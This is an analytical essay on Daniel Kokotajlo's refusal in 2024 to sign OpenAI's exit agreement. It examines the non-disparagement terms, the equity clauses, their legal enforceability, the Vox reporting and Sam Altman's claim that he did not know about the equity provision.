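# Daniel Kokotajlo's refusal to sign OpenAI's exit agreement, and the equity he expected to lose

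## What OpenAI asked departing employees to sign

Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher at OpenAI, left in April 2024 and refused to sign an exit agreement that barred criticism of the company. He expected the refusal to cost him equity that he estimated at about 85 percent of his family's net worth. The journalist Kelsey Piper made the exit terms public on 17 May in the first of two reports for Vox, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, apologised the next day. Within a week, the company said that it was releasing most former staff from the ban on criticism and that it had never taken away anyone's vested equity.

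### Vesting, units and tender offers

Technology start-ups commonly pay their staff partly in equity, a stake in the company that can become worth far more than their salary. Employees earn this stake gradually, or "vest" it. Patrick McKenzie says in *Reporting on tech with Kelsey Piper*, a podcast conversation about the OpenAI story, that employees usually vest nothing during the first year, a quarter of the grant on the first anniversary, and the rest in equal monthly portions over the following three years. OpenAI's standard schedule was the same, so an employee who left after two years would have vested half of a grant and would lose the other half.

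Employees normally lose unvested equity when they leave a company, but they have already done the work for their vested equity. McKenzie likens vested equity to salary that has arrived in a bank account. Most people in the industry see a clawback, in which a company takes back pay or equity that a person has already earned, much as they would see the company taking money out of that account.

OpenAI, a business controlled by a nonprofit, gave employees "profit participation units", which were claims on a share of future profits, instead of ordinary shares. By 2024 employees held their units through a holding company, Aestas Management Company, LLC, which had matching units in a second company, Aestas, LLC. According to Piper, OpenAI treated the units in its pay agreements much as other technology companies treat shares, and employees thought of them that way.

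Holders had few ways to turn their units into money. The cover page of the company agreement of Aestas, LLC (2023) carries a warning that the company may never make a profit and has no obligation to make one, so holders could not count on payouts. Section 7.2 prohibits any transfer without the company's consent. OpenAI also warns outside buyers on its website that it will not recognise a sale that circumvents its transfer restrictions, and that a stake bought this way will have no economic value. In 2024 OpenAI had no stock-market listing in view and, at a valuation above $80 billion, was too expensive for another firm to buy.

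That left tender offers, in which a private company lets holders of its equity sell to buyers it has chosen. According to CNBC's *OpenAI ex-employees worry about company’s control over their millions of dollars* (2024), OpenAI had held three rounds by June 2024: one in mid-2021, one between April and June 2023, and one between November 2023 and March 2024. Former employees typically sold months after current staff. In at least two rounds, they could sell at most $2 million worth, while current employees could sell up to $10 million. Those who had joined competitors sold outside the tender, directly to OpenAI or to investors it had approved. OpenAI said this was because the law required it to give all sellers in a tender the same information, some of which it did not want rivals to see.

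A former employee could therefore own units worth millions on paper but be unable to sell any until OpenAI held a sale and allowed that person to take part.

### The termination letter and the general release

Vox added three versions of the exit papers to its second report on 23 May 2024. One version, which OpenAI used for staff who resigned that year, consists of a termination letter and a "general release", an agreement in which a departing employee gives up legal claims against the company (OpenAI, 2024).

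Most of the letter covers routine matters such as the last day of work, health insurance, and the return of laptops and key cards. Vesting stops on the last day. The trouble came from OpenAI's statement that anyone with vested units is "required to sign a release of claims agreement within 60 days" to keep them. OpenAI cited section 4 of the unit grant agreements, the contracts under which employees had received the units. The letter also classes the departing employee as a "Withdrawn Member" of the holding company, a status under which several of the company's powers over the units apply. The letter doesn't mention criticism of OpenAI, so an employee who read nothing else would have expected to give up only the right to sue.

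The general release runs to 25 paragraphs. Under paragraph 1, an employee who signs keeps the units that have vested by their last day and receives nothing else in return, neither severance pay nor additional equity. Paragraph 2 adds that the employee has no other right to equity, and that the right to keep the vested units depends on the release taking effect.

Several paragraphs contain the usual terms of a release. The employee gives up almost every kind of claim, known or unknown, including wrongful termination, discrimination and whistleblowing claims. The employee may still bring charges to government agencies, give them information and take part in their investigations, but waives any money that might result.

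Under paragraph 10, the employee promises to keep the terms of the agreement "completely confidential", "now and forever". The employee may share them with a lawyer, a tax adviser, an accountant and immediate family, but is liable if any of them reveals the terms. The employee may also disclose what the law requires, exercise labour rights that no contract can waive, and speak about sexual harassment or abuse, unless he or she is the accused.

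Paragraph 12 bars the employee from disclosing OpenAI's proprietary information without written consent from the chief operating officer. OpenAI defined that information broadly enough to include "staffing, practices, contract provisions and philosophies". Much of this overlaps with the confidentiality agreement that staff signed on joining, which stayed in force whether or not they signed the release.

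Paragraph 14 contains the non-disparagement clause, a promise not to make damaging statements about a company, whether or not they reveal secrets. The employee agrees not to make "disparaging, defamatory, libelous, or derogatory statements" to any third party in a manner "reasonably calculated to harm OpenAI's reputation". The promise has no end date, and it also protects OpenAI's officers, directors, employees, investors and affiliates. The paragraph also forbids interference with OpenAI's relations with its current or prospective employees, suppliers and investors. It exempts compliance with laws and court orders, and legally protected activity such as employees acting together over their working conditions.

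Under paragraph 11, if OpenAI establishes a breach, it can recover its legal fees and whatever the employee received under the agreement, including equity. Employees who signed therefore avoided the immediate risk of losing their units, but could still lose them at any time afterwards by saying something that breached the agreement.

Kelsey Piper's first report, *ChatGPT can talk, but OpenAI employees sure can’t* (2024), described the terms more starkly. She wrote that the agreement forbade former employees from criticising OpenAI for the rest of their lives, that even acknowledging the agreement's existence would breach it, and that anyone who refused to sign or broke the terms could lose all their vested equity. The letter and paragraphs 1, 2 and 11 support her account of the equity. She is also right that the ban is lifelong, since nothing in paragraph 14 expires.

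On the other points the 2024 text is somewhat narrower than Piper's summary, though Piper may have worked from another version. Paragraph 14 covers disparaging or derogatory statements made in a way likely to hurt OpenAI's reputation. That would probably include a public warning that the company could not be trusted with dangerous technology, but not a mild technical disagreement. Paragraph 10 makes the terms and the settlement amount confidential, but does not expressly do the same for the agreement's existence. This makes little practical difference, because a former employee who explained their silence by saying "I signed something that stops me from criticising them" would have disclosed a term, and paragraph 12 counts contract provisions as secrets anyway. Piper's summary also leaves out the exemptions for protected activity and for government agencies, but these would not have helped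 someone who wanted to tell a newspaper that OpenAI was being reckless.

### What the holding company could do to the units

The exit papers relied on the company agreement of Aestas, LLC, dated 10 April 2023. Its provisions apply to employees' units through the management company, and they gave OpenAI three forms of leverage.

Under section 7.5(c), if a departing holder does not deliver a general release within 60 days, all their units are automatically "cancelled and reduced to zero", effective the day of departure. The holder must also return any distributions received since that day.

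Section 7.5(d) allows the company to cancel equity on further grounds, at its "sole and absolute discretion". It applies to members whom the company removes because their continued membership would be materially adverse to its interests, because there is "Cause", because they joined in breach of the rules or gave false assurances, or because too many people share in their stake. Vox described the clause more broadly, reporting that it let the company wipe out the vested equity of any employee it terminated. Ceasing to work for OpenAI is a separate ground for removal that is not on this list, so an ordinary resignation seems to fall outside the clause. But the company can use the first ground if it determines "in good faith" that someone's membership would do it material harm, and a former employee who planned to criticise OpenAI in public could reasonably wonder whether that would qualify.

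Under section 7.8(g), the company may also redeem a former employee's interest for cash at "Fair Market Value" at any time. Former employees told CNBC that with every grant they had had to send the US tax authority a document giving the fair market value of the units as $0. Some asked OpenAI whether it could take their units for nothing, and OpenAI replied that it had never required a repurchase at $0. A value of zero on the day of the grant also does not determine what a unit is worth years later, when buyers are paying large sums for it. The worry was still understandable in people who had seen how the company used other clauses.

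Section 7.9 lets the manager, an OpenAI entity, set the size, timing and price of each tender offer and choose "the unitholders and purchasers who may participate". The company could therefore prevent a former employee from selling by leaving them off the list, without taking the drastic step of cancelling their units, which would have invited a lawsuit.

### Seven days, and then a different threat

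The termination letter and the Aestas agreement both gave departing employees 60 days to sign a release, but paragraph 24 of the release made it void unless the employee signed within seven days. Vox reviewed two cases in which the papers expired after a week. When one employee asked for another week to review them, an OpenAI representative answered that the release "requires your signature within 7 days". When another asked for two more weeks, a representative replied, "if you don't sign, it could impact your equity", and added that this was true for everyone and that the company was "just doing things by the book".

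After seven days, only that copy of the release expired. The 60-day period would have continued, and an employee could have asked for a new copy. But section 7.5(c) required every release to be "in form and substance acceptable to the Company", so the employee depended on OpenAI for a valid one. Few people would have worked this out in a week without a lawyer while the company was telling them that their equity was at stake.

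McKenzie, who declined to comment on OpenAI's contract, suggests that the human-resources staff who answer employees at companies in general are often junior, follow instructions from above, and may mean no harm. That could explain the "by the book" emails, but it explains a third case that Vox documented less well.

A former employee declined to sign the first agreement and sought legal counsel. OpenAI then sent him different papers, warning that a person with vested units who did not sign the exit documents, "including the General Release", would "not be eligible to participate in future tender events" or in other sales the company might arrange. CNBC saw the same sentence in an exit agreement that also required sellers to comply with "all applicable company policies, as determined by OpenAI". The 2024 letter with the 60-day rule has no such warning about sales. Between the two versions,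 OpenAI went from threatening to cancel the units to threatening to make them unsellable.

Being shut out of every sale could leave a former employee in nearly the same position as losing the equity. Piper pointed out that OpenAI could do this and still say truthfully that it had never clawed back vested equity. OpenAI told Vox that former employees had historically been able to sell at the same price "regardless of where they work" and that it did not expect this to change. It did not tell Vox whether this applied to people who had not signed, but in June it told CNBC that signing had made no difference in past rounds.

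### Whether the terms would have held up

OpenAI's legal position looks weakest on the contract-law rule that a promise generally binds only if the other side gives something in return. In *Call for Attorneys for OpenAI Employees and Ex-Employees*, an online post from the weeks after the first Vox report, a lawyer argued that the non-disparagement promise was "completely unenforceable" because OpenAI offered nothing new for it. An employer can impose new terms on current staff in exchange for continued employment, because they have no existing right to it. But staff already had a right to their vested units, so letting them keep the units gave them nothing new. The lawyer added that a "general release" ordinarily means giving up the right to sue, and that people who had agreed to sign one had not agreed to lifelong silence.

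The lawyer had no California licence, had not seen the contracts, and cautioned that OpenAI might have added a sweetener or that the original contract might have defined "general release" in an unusual way. The published documents partly resolve both points. Paragraph 1 of the 2024 release contains no sweetener. Section 7.5(c) of the Aestas agreement describes a release of claims about matters up to the date of departure, which is the ordinary meaning, and bars the company from using the release to reduce a leaver's rights over later events. A promise about all future speech fits badly with that. OpenAI's best reply would have been that the phrase "in form and substance acceptable to the Company" allowed it to add terms. An adjudicator would also have had to look at section 4 of the unit grant agreements, on which the letter relied. The lawyer's case is good on the available text, but an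 employee with millions at stake could not have treated it as certain.

Section 12964.5 of the California Government Code bars employers from using a separation agreement to stop people from disclosing unlawful acts in the workplace. If a non-disparagement clause restricts what they can say about working conditions, the agreement must include, "in substantial form", a sentence saying that it doesn't prevent them from discussing conduct they have reason to believe is unlawful. OpenAI's 2024 release has no such sentence. Its exemptions for sexual harassment, labour rights and government agencies cover some of the same disclosures, and the company might have argued that they were enough. If they were not, the offending provision would be unenforceable.

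The same section gives employees at least five business days to consult a lawyer about a separation agreement. OpenAI's seven-day deadline probably met this minimum, since seven calendar days normally include exactly five business days. The section also expressly permits general releases. It protects only the disclosure of conduct that the employee reasonably believes is unlawful, so it would have done little for someone who thought OpenAI was behaving legally but dangerously.

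Federal labour law offered a third ground for challenging the agreement. In *McLaren Macomb* (2023), the National Labor Relations Board, the agency that enforces the main US statute on workers' collective rights, ruled against a Michigan hospital that had offered 11 furloughed employees severance agreements with broad non-disparagement clauses and a requirement to keep the terms secret. Hunton Andrews Kurth's *NLRB Rules Severance Agreements with Confidentiality Provisions Violate Employee NLRA Rights* explains that, under the ruling, merely offering such an agreement was unlawful if its terms tended to interfere with employees' rights under the statute. The statute covers most private employers, whether or not they have a union.

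Paragraphs 10 and 14 of OpenAI's release closely resemble the hospital's clauses, but the ruling might not have applied to them. JD Supra notes that the hospital's employees were not supervisors, and the ruling might not have protected a senior member of OpenAI's staff. The statute protects workers who act together over pay and conditions, and it is hard to classify a warning about a technology's long-term dangers as such action. OpenAI had also written an exemption for these rights into both paragraphs, which the board might or might not have found sufficient.

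The ruling's future is also in doubt. It was in force when OpenAI sent out its 2024 papers, but in February 2025 the board's acting general counsel withdrew the guidance on how to apply it, according to McNees. In 2026 the board's two Republican members declined to revisit a severance case because, Fisher Phillips reports, the board by custom overturns precedent only with three votes. The Senate confirmed a third Republican on 7 August 2026, and Troutman Pepper Locke (2026) expects the new majority to reconsider the standards for severance agreements.

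Lawyers who advise employers regarded the clauses in *McLaren Macomb* as normal. Bracewell observed that many companies put similar ones in their releases, and Taft's *A New NLRB Majority* calls such provisions "standard". In the conversation with McKenzie, Piper also said that companies quite often pay leavers for a promise not to disparage them, and that the story would not have spread as it did if vested equity had not been involved. An AI researcher who can easily find another job may turn down a severance payment and keep the freedom to talk, but it is much harder to give up several years of past earnings.

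Piper consulted four experts in employment and labour law on that point. One of them, the California employment lawyer Chambord Benton-Hayes, told her that a threat to claw back vested equity was "egregious and unusual". McKenzie does recall one dissenter in the industry, a partner at a venture-capital firm who argued in print that companies are right to cancel the vested equity of people who leave because this avoids diluting everyone else's stakes.

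Doug Brayley, a partner at the law firm Ropes & Gray, told CNBC that OpenAI seemed to be "playing hardball" but was hardly alone in handling resales of its equity this way. He said private companies generally keep a lot of discretion over repurchases of their equity. His remarks suggest that the power to choose sellers in a tender offer is fairly ordinary, but they give less support to the 60-day rule in the termination letter because they are about resale. The clauses that Bracewell and Taft consider normal belong to severance agreements, in which an employer typically pays extra for the employee's silence, whereas OpenAI was offering people only what they had already earned.

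## Kokotajlo's refusal and what he expected to lose

Kokotajlo joined OpenAI in 2022 as a governance researcher, and his job included forecasting how fast AI would progress. He received the company's exit papers about two years later, in April 2024. Forum users noticed his resignation on 18 April, according to a timeline in a forum thread by William S, another former employee. Between then and Vox's first report on 17 May, Kokotajlo wrote about the equity on LessWrong, a web forum popular with people who worry about advanced AI.

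Kokotajlo returned to the subject in a thread on X on 4 June 2024. He gave his longest account in April 2025, to the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in *2027 Intelligence Explosion*. His LessWrong comments are the best evidence of what he expected to lose, because he wrote them before the press and OpenAI's staff had supported him.

### Why he left

Kokotajlo's LessWrong profile, quoted in Gizmodo's *Daniel Kokotajlo*, said he quit OpenAI due to "losing confidence that it would behave responsibly around the ...". AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is the industry's term for a program that can do anything a human can. The forum post *Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike resign from OpenAI [updated]* reproduces his May remark to Vox that he had "gradually lost trust in OpenAI leadership". In his June thread, he added that he had joined hoping OpenAI would put much more into safety research as its systems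 became more capable, but that this never happened.

The most detailed version is in a June 2024 New York Times article, which the NZ Herald republished. In an earlier job at an AI safety organisation, Kokotajlo had predicted that AGI might arrive in 2050. By June 2024 he saw a 50 percent chance of it by 2027, and a 70 percent chance that advanced AI would destroy or catastrophically harm humanity. OpenAI and Microsoft had a joint "deployment safety board" to review new models before release, but he said it rarely seemed to slow anything down. For example, he said he had heard that Microsoft tested a new version of Bing in India in 2022 without the board's approval, and that some OpenAI employees believed it contained the unreleased GPT-4. He said the board learned of the tests and did nothing to stop a wider release. Microsoft disputed this, saying the tests in India had not used any OpenAI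 model.

In 2023 Kokotajlo told Altman that OpenAI should "pivot to safety". He said Altman claimed to agree, but little changed. When he quit the following April, he wrote to his team that "the world isn't ready, and we aren't ready."

Many of his colleagues seem to have had similar reasons for leaving. Fortune (2024) reported in August that only about 16 of the roughly 30 people who had worked on AGI safety at OpenAI remained. Kokotajlo told the magazine that nobody had coordinated the departures and that people were "sort of individually giving up". Very few of those who left are known to have turned down the exit agreement, so his reasons for leaving alone don't explain his refusal.

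### Why he would not sign

On LessWrong, Kokotajlo wrote that he wanted to retain his "ability to criticize the company in the future". He added that he wasn't sure yet what he would want to say, and that media attention scared him a bit. He was therefore giving up the equity without knowing whether he would ever use that ability.

In the June thread, Kokotajlo also raised a moral objection. He wrote that he and his wife "thought hard about it" and decided that his freedom to speak up mattered more than the equity. He told OpenAI that he could not sign because he did not think the policy was ethical. The company accepted this, and they parted ways. He also wrote that both the paperwork and his communications with OpenAI had made clear that he would lose his vested equity in 60 days if he refused.

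He told Patel in 2025 that the outcome had been far from certain. He and his wife talked to friends and took legal advice. He did not know whether such agreements were standard practice. The argument he found hardest to dismiss was that he should sign and criticise OpenAI later anyway, because the company would never dare to sue him or touch his equity. He suspected many of his former colleagues had accepted this argument.

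The argument had some force, since a lawsuit against a former safety researcher would have drawn attention to the terms OpenAI was keeping secret. But signing would only have postponed the risk, because OpenAI could still recover the equity after a breach. It would also have required him to make a promise he expected to break. He told Patel that he had been "so afraid" throughout, more than he needed to be, and above all afraid of breaking the law. That fear may have made refusing openly seem safer than signing the agreement and then breaking it.

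Kokotajlo's forecasts also made the money matter less to him. He thought superintelligent AI would probably transform the world by the end of the decade, and he asked himself whether he would rather have the extra money once that was over. He said the money made basically no difference to his family's well-being because he had worked at OpenAI for two years and had "plenty of money now". He said this a year later, when he already knew how things had turned out, but he had written much the same on LessWrong in 2024: "we are doing fine, please don't worry about us."

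Kokotajlo expected a small news story at some point and some sympathy from people in AI safety. He did not foresee the scandal, and he was surprised that OpenAI's employees came out in support of him. Patel called the threat an obvious bluff in retrospect, but Kokotajlo assumed when he made his decision that he would lose the money.

### What "85 percent" meant

Kokotajlo wrote that it was unclear how to value the equity he had given up, but that it "probably would have been about 85% of my family's net worth at least". Another user asked whether, for every $85 he had given up, his family's net worth was $100 or $15. He answered, "The latter."

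According to Kokotajlo's answer, the equity made up 85 of every 100 dollars his family would have had with it, leaving them with 15. On the alternative reading, they would have given up 85 dollars for every 100 they kept, a much smaller sacrifice.

A September 2024 TIME profile put the equity at approximately $2 million. If that was 85 percent of the total, the total was about $2.35 million, and losing the equity would have left about $350,000. On the reading that Kokotajlo rejected, the loss would have left about $2.35 million. The New York Times article in the NZ Herald put the equity at roughly $1.7 million, "the vast majority of his net worth", and attributed the figure to Kokotajlo.

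| Estimate of the equity | What remained on his reading | What would have remained on the other reading |
|---|---|---|
| TIME: about $2 million | about $350,000 | about $2.35 million |
| NZ Herald: about $1.7 million | about $300,000 | about $2 million |

The figures in the middle column are upper limits because of the phrase "at least." If equity worth $1.7 million was instead 90 percent of the total, losing it would have left the family with about $190,000.

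Neither article explains how anyone reached its figure. OpenAI's units have no market price, so an estimate depends on which sale price or company valuation a person uses and whether they deduct tax. The difference could also come from rounding or mixing up two numbers, since $1.7 million is exactly 85 percent of $2 million. The lower figure is better sourced because it came from Kokotajlo himself, while TIME gave no source for its figure. Both fit his description of the loss as most of what his family had.

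Kokotajlo wrote in the past tense of the equity he "gave up", but under the terms of the papers he had not yet lost it. He expected the loss and had chosen to accept it. If he left between 1 and 18 April, the 60 days for signing a release ended between 31 May and 17 June, after he had written the comments.

### What he still could not say

Kokotajlo still had confidentiality obligations after refusing to sign the exit agreement. He wrote on LessWrong that the confidentiality agreement he had signed when he joined OpenAI still applied, but that he "didn't take on any additional obligations" when he left. TIME reported in September that confidentiality agreements still restricted him.

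For many criticisms, confidentiality was a more important restriction than non-disparagement. A former employee who did sign the release made this point in a comment on *Non-Disparagement Canaries for OpenAI*, an online post from the weeks after Vox's reports. Confidentiality already rules out any criticism based on what a person observed inside a company, the commenter wrote, so a non-disparagement clause matters only for criticism based on public information. The commenter thought that researchers also held back because AI companies can punish critics informally, for example by cooperating less with them or making life harder for their colleagues, and because researchers would rather be neutral experts than campaigners.

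This probably understates what the clause covered. Former employees can give an overall judgement of a company without revealing secrets, and their judgement carries weight because they worked there. Kokotajlo told the New York Times in June that OpenAI was "recklessly racing" to be first to AGI. The confidentiality agreement would hardly have prevented him from saying that, but the release probably would have.

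### The debate over whether it was worth it

The LessWrong discussion began when the user simeon_c proposed that funders of AI safety work give Kokotajlo money or public recognition. The user thought that repaying the whole loss might be too much, but that a partial payment would reward him and encourage others to refuse. One participant considered raising a substantial fraction of the sum. Another suggested funding a lawsuit against OpenAI instead, since the threat to cancel equity would probably fail in court. This participant argued that a legal precedent would also reassure employees who might never hear of a donor willing to compensate them, and that it would not leave OpenAI with the benefit of the cancelled equity.

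Kokotajlo wrote that he did not know whether the sacrifice had been worth it. One participant then asked whether, if he would otherwise have given the money away, his freedom to speak was worth more than the good the donations could have done.

Kokotajlo believed that wealth would matter little after a transformation by AI, but $1.7 million or more could have paid for a lot of safety research before then. A commenter on *Non-Disparagement Canaries* made the same point to someone who argued that money would be useless after such a transformation. But the equity was not cash. The former employee who had signed the release reported pledging in 2021 to donate 80 percent of their OpenAI equity, but the company did not let them donate the units or put them in a charitable fund. They had to wait for a tender offer, as Kokotajlo would have. A donor who had signed also could not have used the money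 to criticise OpenAI in their own name.

One participant argued that Kokotajlo had clearly made the right choice, even on altruistic grounds. They thought that signing a non-disclosure agreement with a major AI developer, and especially a non-disparagement agreement, should probably disqualify someone from any leadership position in AI safety, above all in policy. They believed Kokotajlo had a good chance of holding such a position and that few people could do that work, so his independence was worth more than the money.

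Another participant strongly disagreed about non-disclosure agreements. This person had signed at least three with OpenAI, for a month's work, an event and a talk at its office, and thought they were harmless because they covered only information learned under them. The participant considered secret non-disparagement agreements much worse, and thought that signing one should probably disqualify people from roles in which others might take their silence about a company as a good sign.

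The first participant agreed that non-disclosure agreements about specific information were fine, but said the ones OpenAI gave its full-time staff seemed far broader. People who were unsure where they stood legally tended to say almost nothing about a company, and if an agreement was itself secret, nobody outside could check its scope. The participant suggested that people publicly list their non-disclosure agreements. Someone else doubted this would help, because most such agreements are irrelevant and the most important duties of secrecy are often unwritten.

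The objection is a good one against a blanket rule. If someone has agreed not to repeat what OpenAI showed guests at an event, an outsider can infer almost nothing from that about whether the person can judge the company fairly, and Kokotajlo remained under a broader confidentiality agreement. But the objection doesn't weaken the case against a secret ban on criticism, which distorts the evidence available to everyone else. If former staff may praise a company but not criticise it, and may not reveal the ban, the public will hear a better opinion of the company than the staff actually hold.

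*Non-Disparagement Canaries* later applied this reasoning to former OpenAI employees in government AI safety institutes and in organisations that test AI models. A critic in the discussion replied that people in those jobs already have good reason not to disparage companies in public, so a ban may make little difference to them. Someone answered that a hidden personal incentive to keep quiet still matters when an official does need to speak, and the critic agreed that the original comment had been too strong. Disclosing the agreement and being released from it would solve most of the problem, so a permanent bar on leadership seems harsher than necessary, particularly for people who signed without understanding the terms.

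### Whether anyone else refused

Patel asked Kokotajlo why he had been the first person to call OpenAI's bluff. In May 2024, a person close to the company had told Piper that they knew of nobody before Kokotajlo who had not signed.

Kokotajlo thought some people had never noticed the choice. Several of his friends signed on their last day without reading everything, and the warning about equity came pages before the ban on criticism. The former employee who wrote about confidentiality similarly said it had never occurred to them that OpenAI could take back their equity, and that they had assumed the clause did not cover reasonable, factual criticism.

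Leopold Aschenbrenner, a researcher whom OpenAI had fired by 11 April 2024 for alleged leaking, also refused to sign. Kokotajlo believed that Aschenbrenner's case came slightly before his own. Aschenbrenner had worked at OpenAI for less than a year and had no vested equity. As Kokotajlo understood it, the company offered to let Aschenbrenner vest some if he signed, and he refused. Unlike Aschenbrenner, who turned down a large payment for his silence, Kokotajlo risked losing pay he had already earned.

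The former employee whom OpenAI threatened to exclude from future sales had also declined to sign at first, but Vox did not name him, date his refusal or report whether he eventually signed. He was probably not Kokotajlo, who said that OpenAI had accepted his decision, but the two descriptions could fit the same person. Vox also wrote that "most" former employees gave in, and OpenAI told Vox that it had never taken vested equity "even when people didn't sign the departure documents". Both statements suggest that others refused, but neither shows how many or when.

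Cullen O'Keefe, who left OpenAI in the same month as Kokotajlo, has said that he is under no non-disparagement obligation to the company, but this does not establish that he refused to sign the agreement. *Non-Disparagement Canaries for OpenAI* lists him with Gretchen Krueger and Evan Hubinger as people who either did not sign the agreement or never received it, and someone who never received it could not have refused it. Others on the list report that they did not sign, but a person could avoid signing without giving anything up. One former employee said in the discussion that they had left before any of their equity vested.

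Kokotajlo is therefore the first person publicly known to have refused when vested equity was at stake. The evidence doesn't show that he was the only one. More broadly, Aschenbrenner also turned down OpenAI's terms at a large personal loss.

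## The Vox reports and what Sam Altman said he knew

About a month after Kokotajlo left OpenAI, two much better-known people, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, resigned. Sutskever, a co-founder and the chief scientist, and Leike had together led the "superalignment" team, which worked on keeping highly capable AI under human control. They resigned in the week of 13 May 2024, just as OpenAI was introducing a version of ChatGPT that could hold a spoken conversation. Sutskever had taken part in the board's brief removal of Altman in November 2023 and had then publicly regretted it. Leike wrote only "I resigned," while Sutskever left a friendly message saying he was confident that OpenAI would build AGI safely.

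Some outsiders wondered whether OpenAI had forced the two out, while others wondered whether they were protesting against a secret project. Former staff who might have known kept quiet. On the morning of Friday 17 May, Leike explained his departure on X. He had disagreed with the leadership about "the company's core priorities for quite some time", Fortune (2024) reported, and he accused OpenAI of putting new products ahead of safety.

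### The first report and OpenAI's reply

Piper published her first report the same day and attributed the silence to a promise former employees had made never to criticise the company. She took the terms from the exit agreement, which she had seen. Kokotajlo was her only named example of what happened to people who refused, and she relied on his public posts. She wrote that he "had to surrender" what would probably have become a huge sum. That matched his own wording on LessWrong, though his 60 days to sign had not yet run out. Her report established that OpenAI was making a threat but contained no case of the company carrying it out.

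The agreement explained only part of the silence. Leike criticised OpenAI on the day Vox published its report, and it isn't clear whether he had signed anything by then. Sutskever may have meant his kind words. But once people knew about the agreement, they could no longer assume such messages were sincere.

Piper also compared the terms with OpenAI's professed wish for outside scrutiny. Greg Brockman, another co-founder, had told her in 2019 that AGI should not be "just a Silicon Valley thing" and that the company wanted broad input on how to govern the technology. She argued that the exit terms silenced the people who knew most about what was happening at the company.

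OpenAI did not answer Piper in time for publication. Afterwards, a spokesperson sent her a statement that the company had "never canceled any current or former employee's vested equity" and would not do so if people declined to sign when they left. Piper's sources close to OpenAI told her that they understood this to be a change of policy. When she asked whether it was, the spokesperson replied, "This statement reflects reality."

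The spokesperson dodged her question. OpenAI could have threatened people for years without ever cancelling a unit, so its claim about the past was consistent with her report. But its promise about the future contradicted the termination letter, which required staff to sign a release to keep their units. Either the policy had just changed or OpenAI had been threatening departing staff with something it did not intend to do, and the spokesperson did not say which.

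### Altman's post and the second report

Altman responded on X the following afternoon, Saturday 18 May. He wrote that OpenAI had never clawed back anyone's vested equity and would not do so if people refused to sign a separation or non-disparagement agreement. He admitted that earlier exit papers had contained "a provision about potential equity cancellation" and said it should never have been in any document. He wrote, "i did not know this was happening and i should have", and called it one of the few times he had been genuinely embarrassed running the company. He said staff had been fixing the paperwork for about a month, and that any former employee worried about an old agreement could contact him.

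Piper was reading the company agreement of Aestas, LLC, which OpenAI had cited as the source of its power over the units. She checked the signature page to see who had set up the arrangement and found three signatures, all Altman's. She messaged her boss that Sunday night, and Vox published her second report on Wednesday 22 May. The report drew on hundreds of pages of leaked documents, including exit papers that other senior executives had signed.

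| Document | Who signed it | What it meant for vested units |
|---|---|---|
| Aestas company agreement, 10 April 2023 | Sam Altman, chief executive | OpenAI could cancel them if the holder gave no release within 60 days, and could decide who took part in sales |
| Termination letter | Jason Kwon, chief strategy officer, and Diane Yoon, vice-president of people | The employee had to sign a release within 60 days to keep them |
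| General release | Brad Lightcap, chief operating officer | The employee kept them in exchange for promises that included lifelong non-disparagement |

Piper's second report did not contradict Altman's statement that OpenAI had never clawed back vested equity. It described threats and pressure but no cancelled units. Employees apparently had no equity other than profit participation units, and OpenAI's memo of 23 May to former staff referred to units by name, which counts against some readers' suspicion that the phrase "vested equity" was chosen to leave these units out. But the lack of cancellations proves less than it seems to, because most people had signed and OpenAI had had few occasions to carry out the threat.

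Altman's promise for the future was explicit only about people who did not sign. Those who had signed could still have their equity reclaimed by OpenAI if they broke the agreement. Altman offered them a private conversation, which someone afraid of the company might well not have wanted. He added that "vested equity is vested equity, full stop", which could cover everybody, but a post on X does not obviously amend a contract. He did not mention tender offers, although OpenAI had told at least one former employee in writing that he could not take part in them without signing.

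The documents confirm that the provision existed, as Altman said, but they also show more than he acknowledged. He placed it in "previous exit docs", but the underlying power was in the Aestas agreement, which governed everyone's units and was not an exit document. OpenAI could have deleted the sentence from its termination letter and kept the power.

Kwon gave some support to the claim that staff were already fixing the paperwork. In a message to employees, leaked to Vox, he wrote that the provision had been in place since 2019 and that "The team did catch this ~month ago." He took the blame for the team not catching it sooner. His estimate puts the discovery in the second half of April, but OpenAI was still issuing papers of this type, with Lightcap's signature, on 29 April. According to another account, the company said it noticed the terms in February and began revising them in April,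 which would mean it kept using them for more than two months after noticing them. Redrafting a contract can take weeks, but OpenAI could have stopped pressing people to sign the old one in the meantime.

The date Kwon gave is close to that of Kokotajlo's refusal. Kokotajlo had told the company in April that he could not sign because he thought the policy was unethical, and his objection may have led someone to look at the clause again. This is only a guess from the timing, and it would be wrong if the company had already noticed the problem in February.

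### Whether Altman knew

The signature page proves that Altman signed an agreement that let OpenAI cancel vested units. It does not disprove his claim of ignorance, since he could have signed the agreement without knowing everything in it.

When Altman denied knowing "this was happening", he could have meant the provision itself or the practice of using it to make departing staff promise silence. Piper took him to mean that he did not know OpenAI had provisions threatening equity. If he meant the practice, the Aestas agreement is weak evidence against him, because it requires only a release of legal claims and contains no ban on criticism. Someone could have read the whole agreement without learning what the human-resources department was putting into the release. If he meant the provision, the agreement is much more damaging, because the document he signed includes the power to cancel units.

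There is a reasonable case for believing him on either reading. Chief executives sign many long documents that lawyers have drafted and others have checked. By Kwon's account, the provision was four years old when Altman signed the 2023 agreement, and people may not have pointed out a term carried over from earlier paperwork. Some people also argued in his defence that a shrewd executive would never have knowingly approved terms so damaging and so likely to come out. That argument is poor, because the terms stayed out of the press for about five years, and whoever approved them might reasonably have expected the secrecy to last.

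Critics of Altman's account pointed out that the term was unusual. A lawyer would normally want the client's approval before writing in a power to cancel vested equity. The agreement also set out how employees' equity worked, which a start-up's chief executive would be expected to take an interest in. Piper found it hard to see how the leadership could have signed all these papers "without realizing this situation was happening".

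Another objection to Altman's account is that almost everyone who left had signed a lifelong promise not to disparage OpenAI, even though the company paid them nothing extra for it. An executive who knew this should have wondered why they agreed. This argument works only if Altman knew about the non-disparagement clauses. The signature page does not show that he did, but he did not deny it in his post. He expressed embarrassment about the threat to equity, and mentioned non-disparagement only to promise that refusing it would not cost anyone their equity.

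The other executives are in a harder position than Altman because Kwon and Yoon signed a letter that plainly stated the condition on vested units, and Lightcap signed the release in which the employee's only reward was keeping those units. They may have been signing a standard template that they seldom reread. Kwon's statement that the team had only recently "caught" the provision is difficult to accept without some such explanation.

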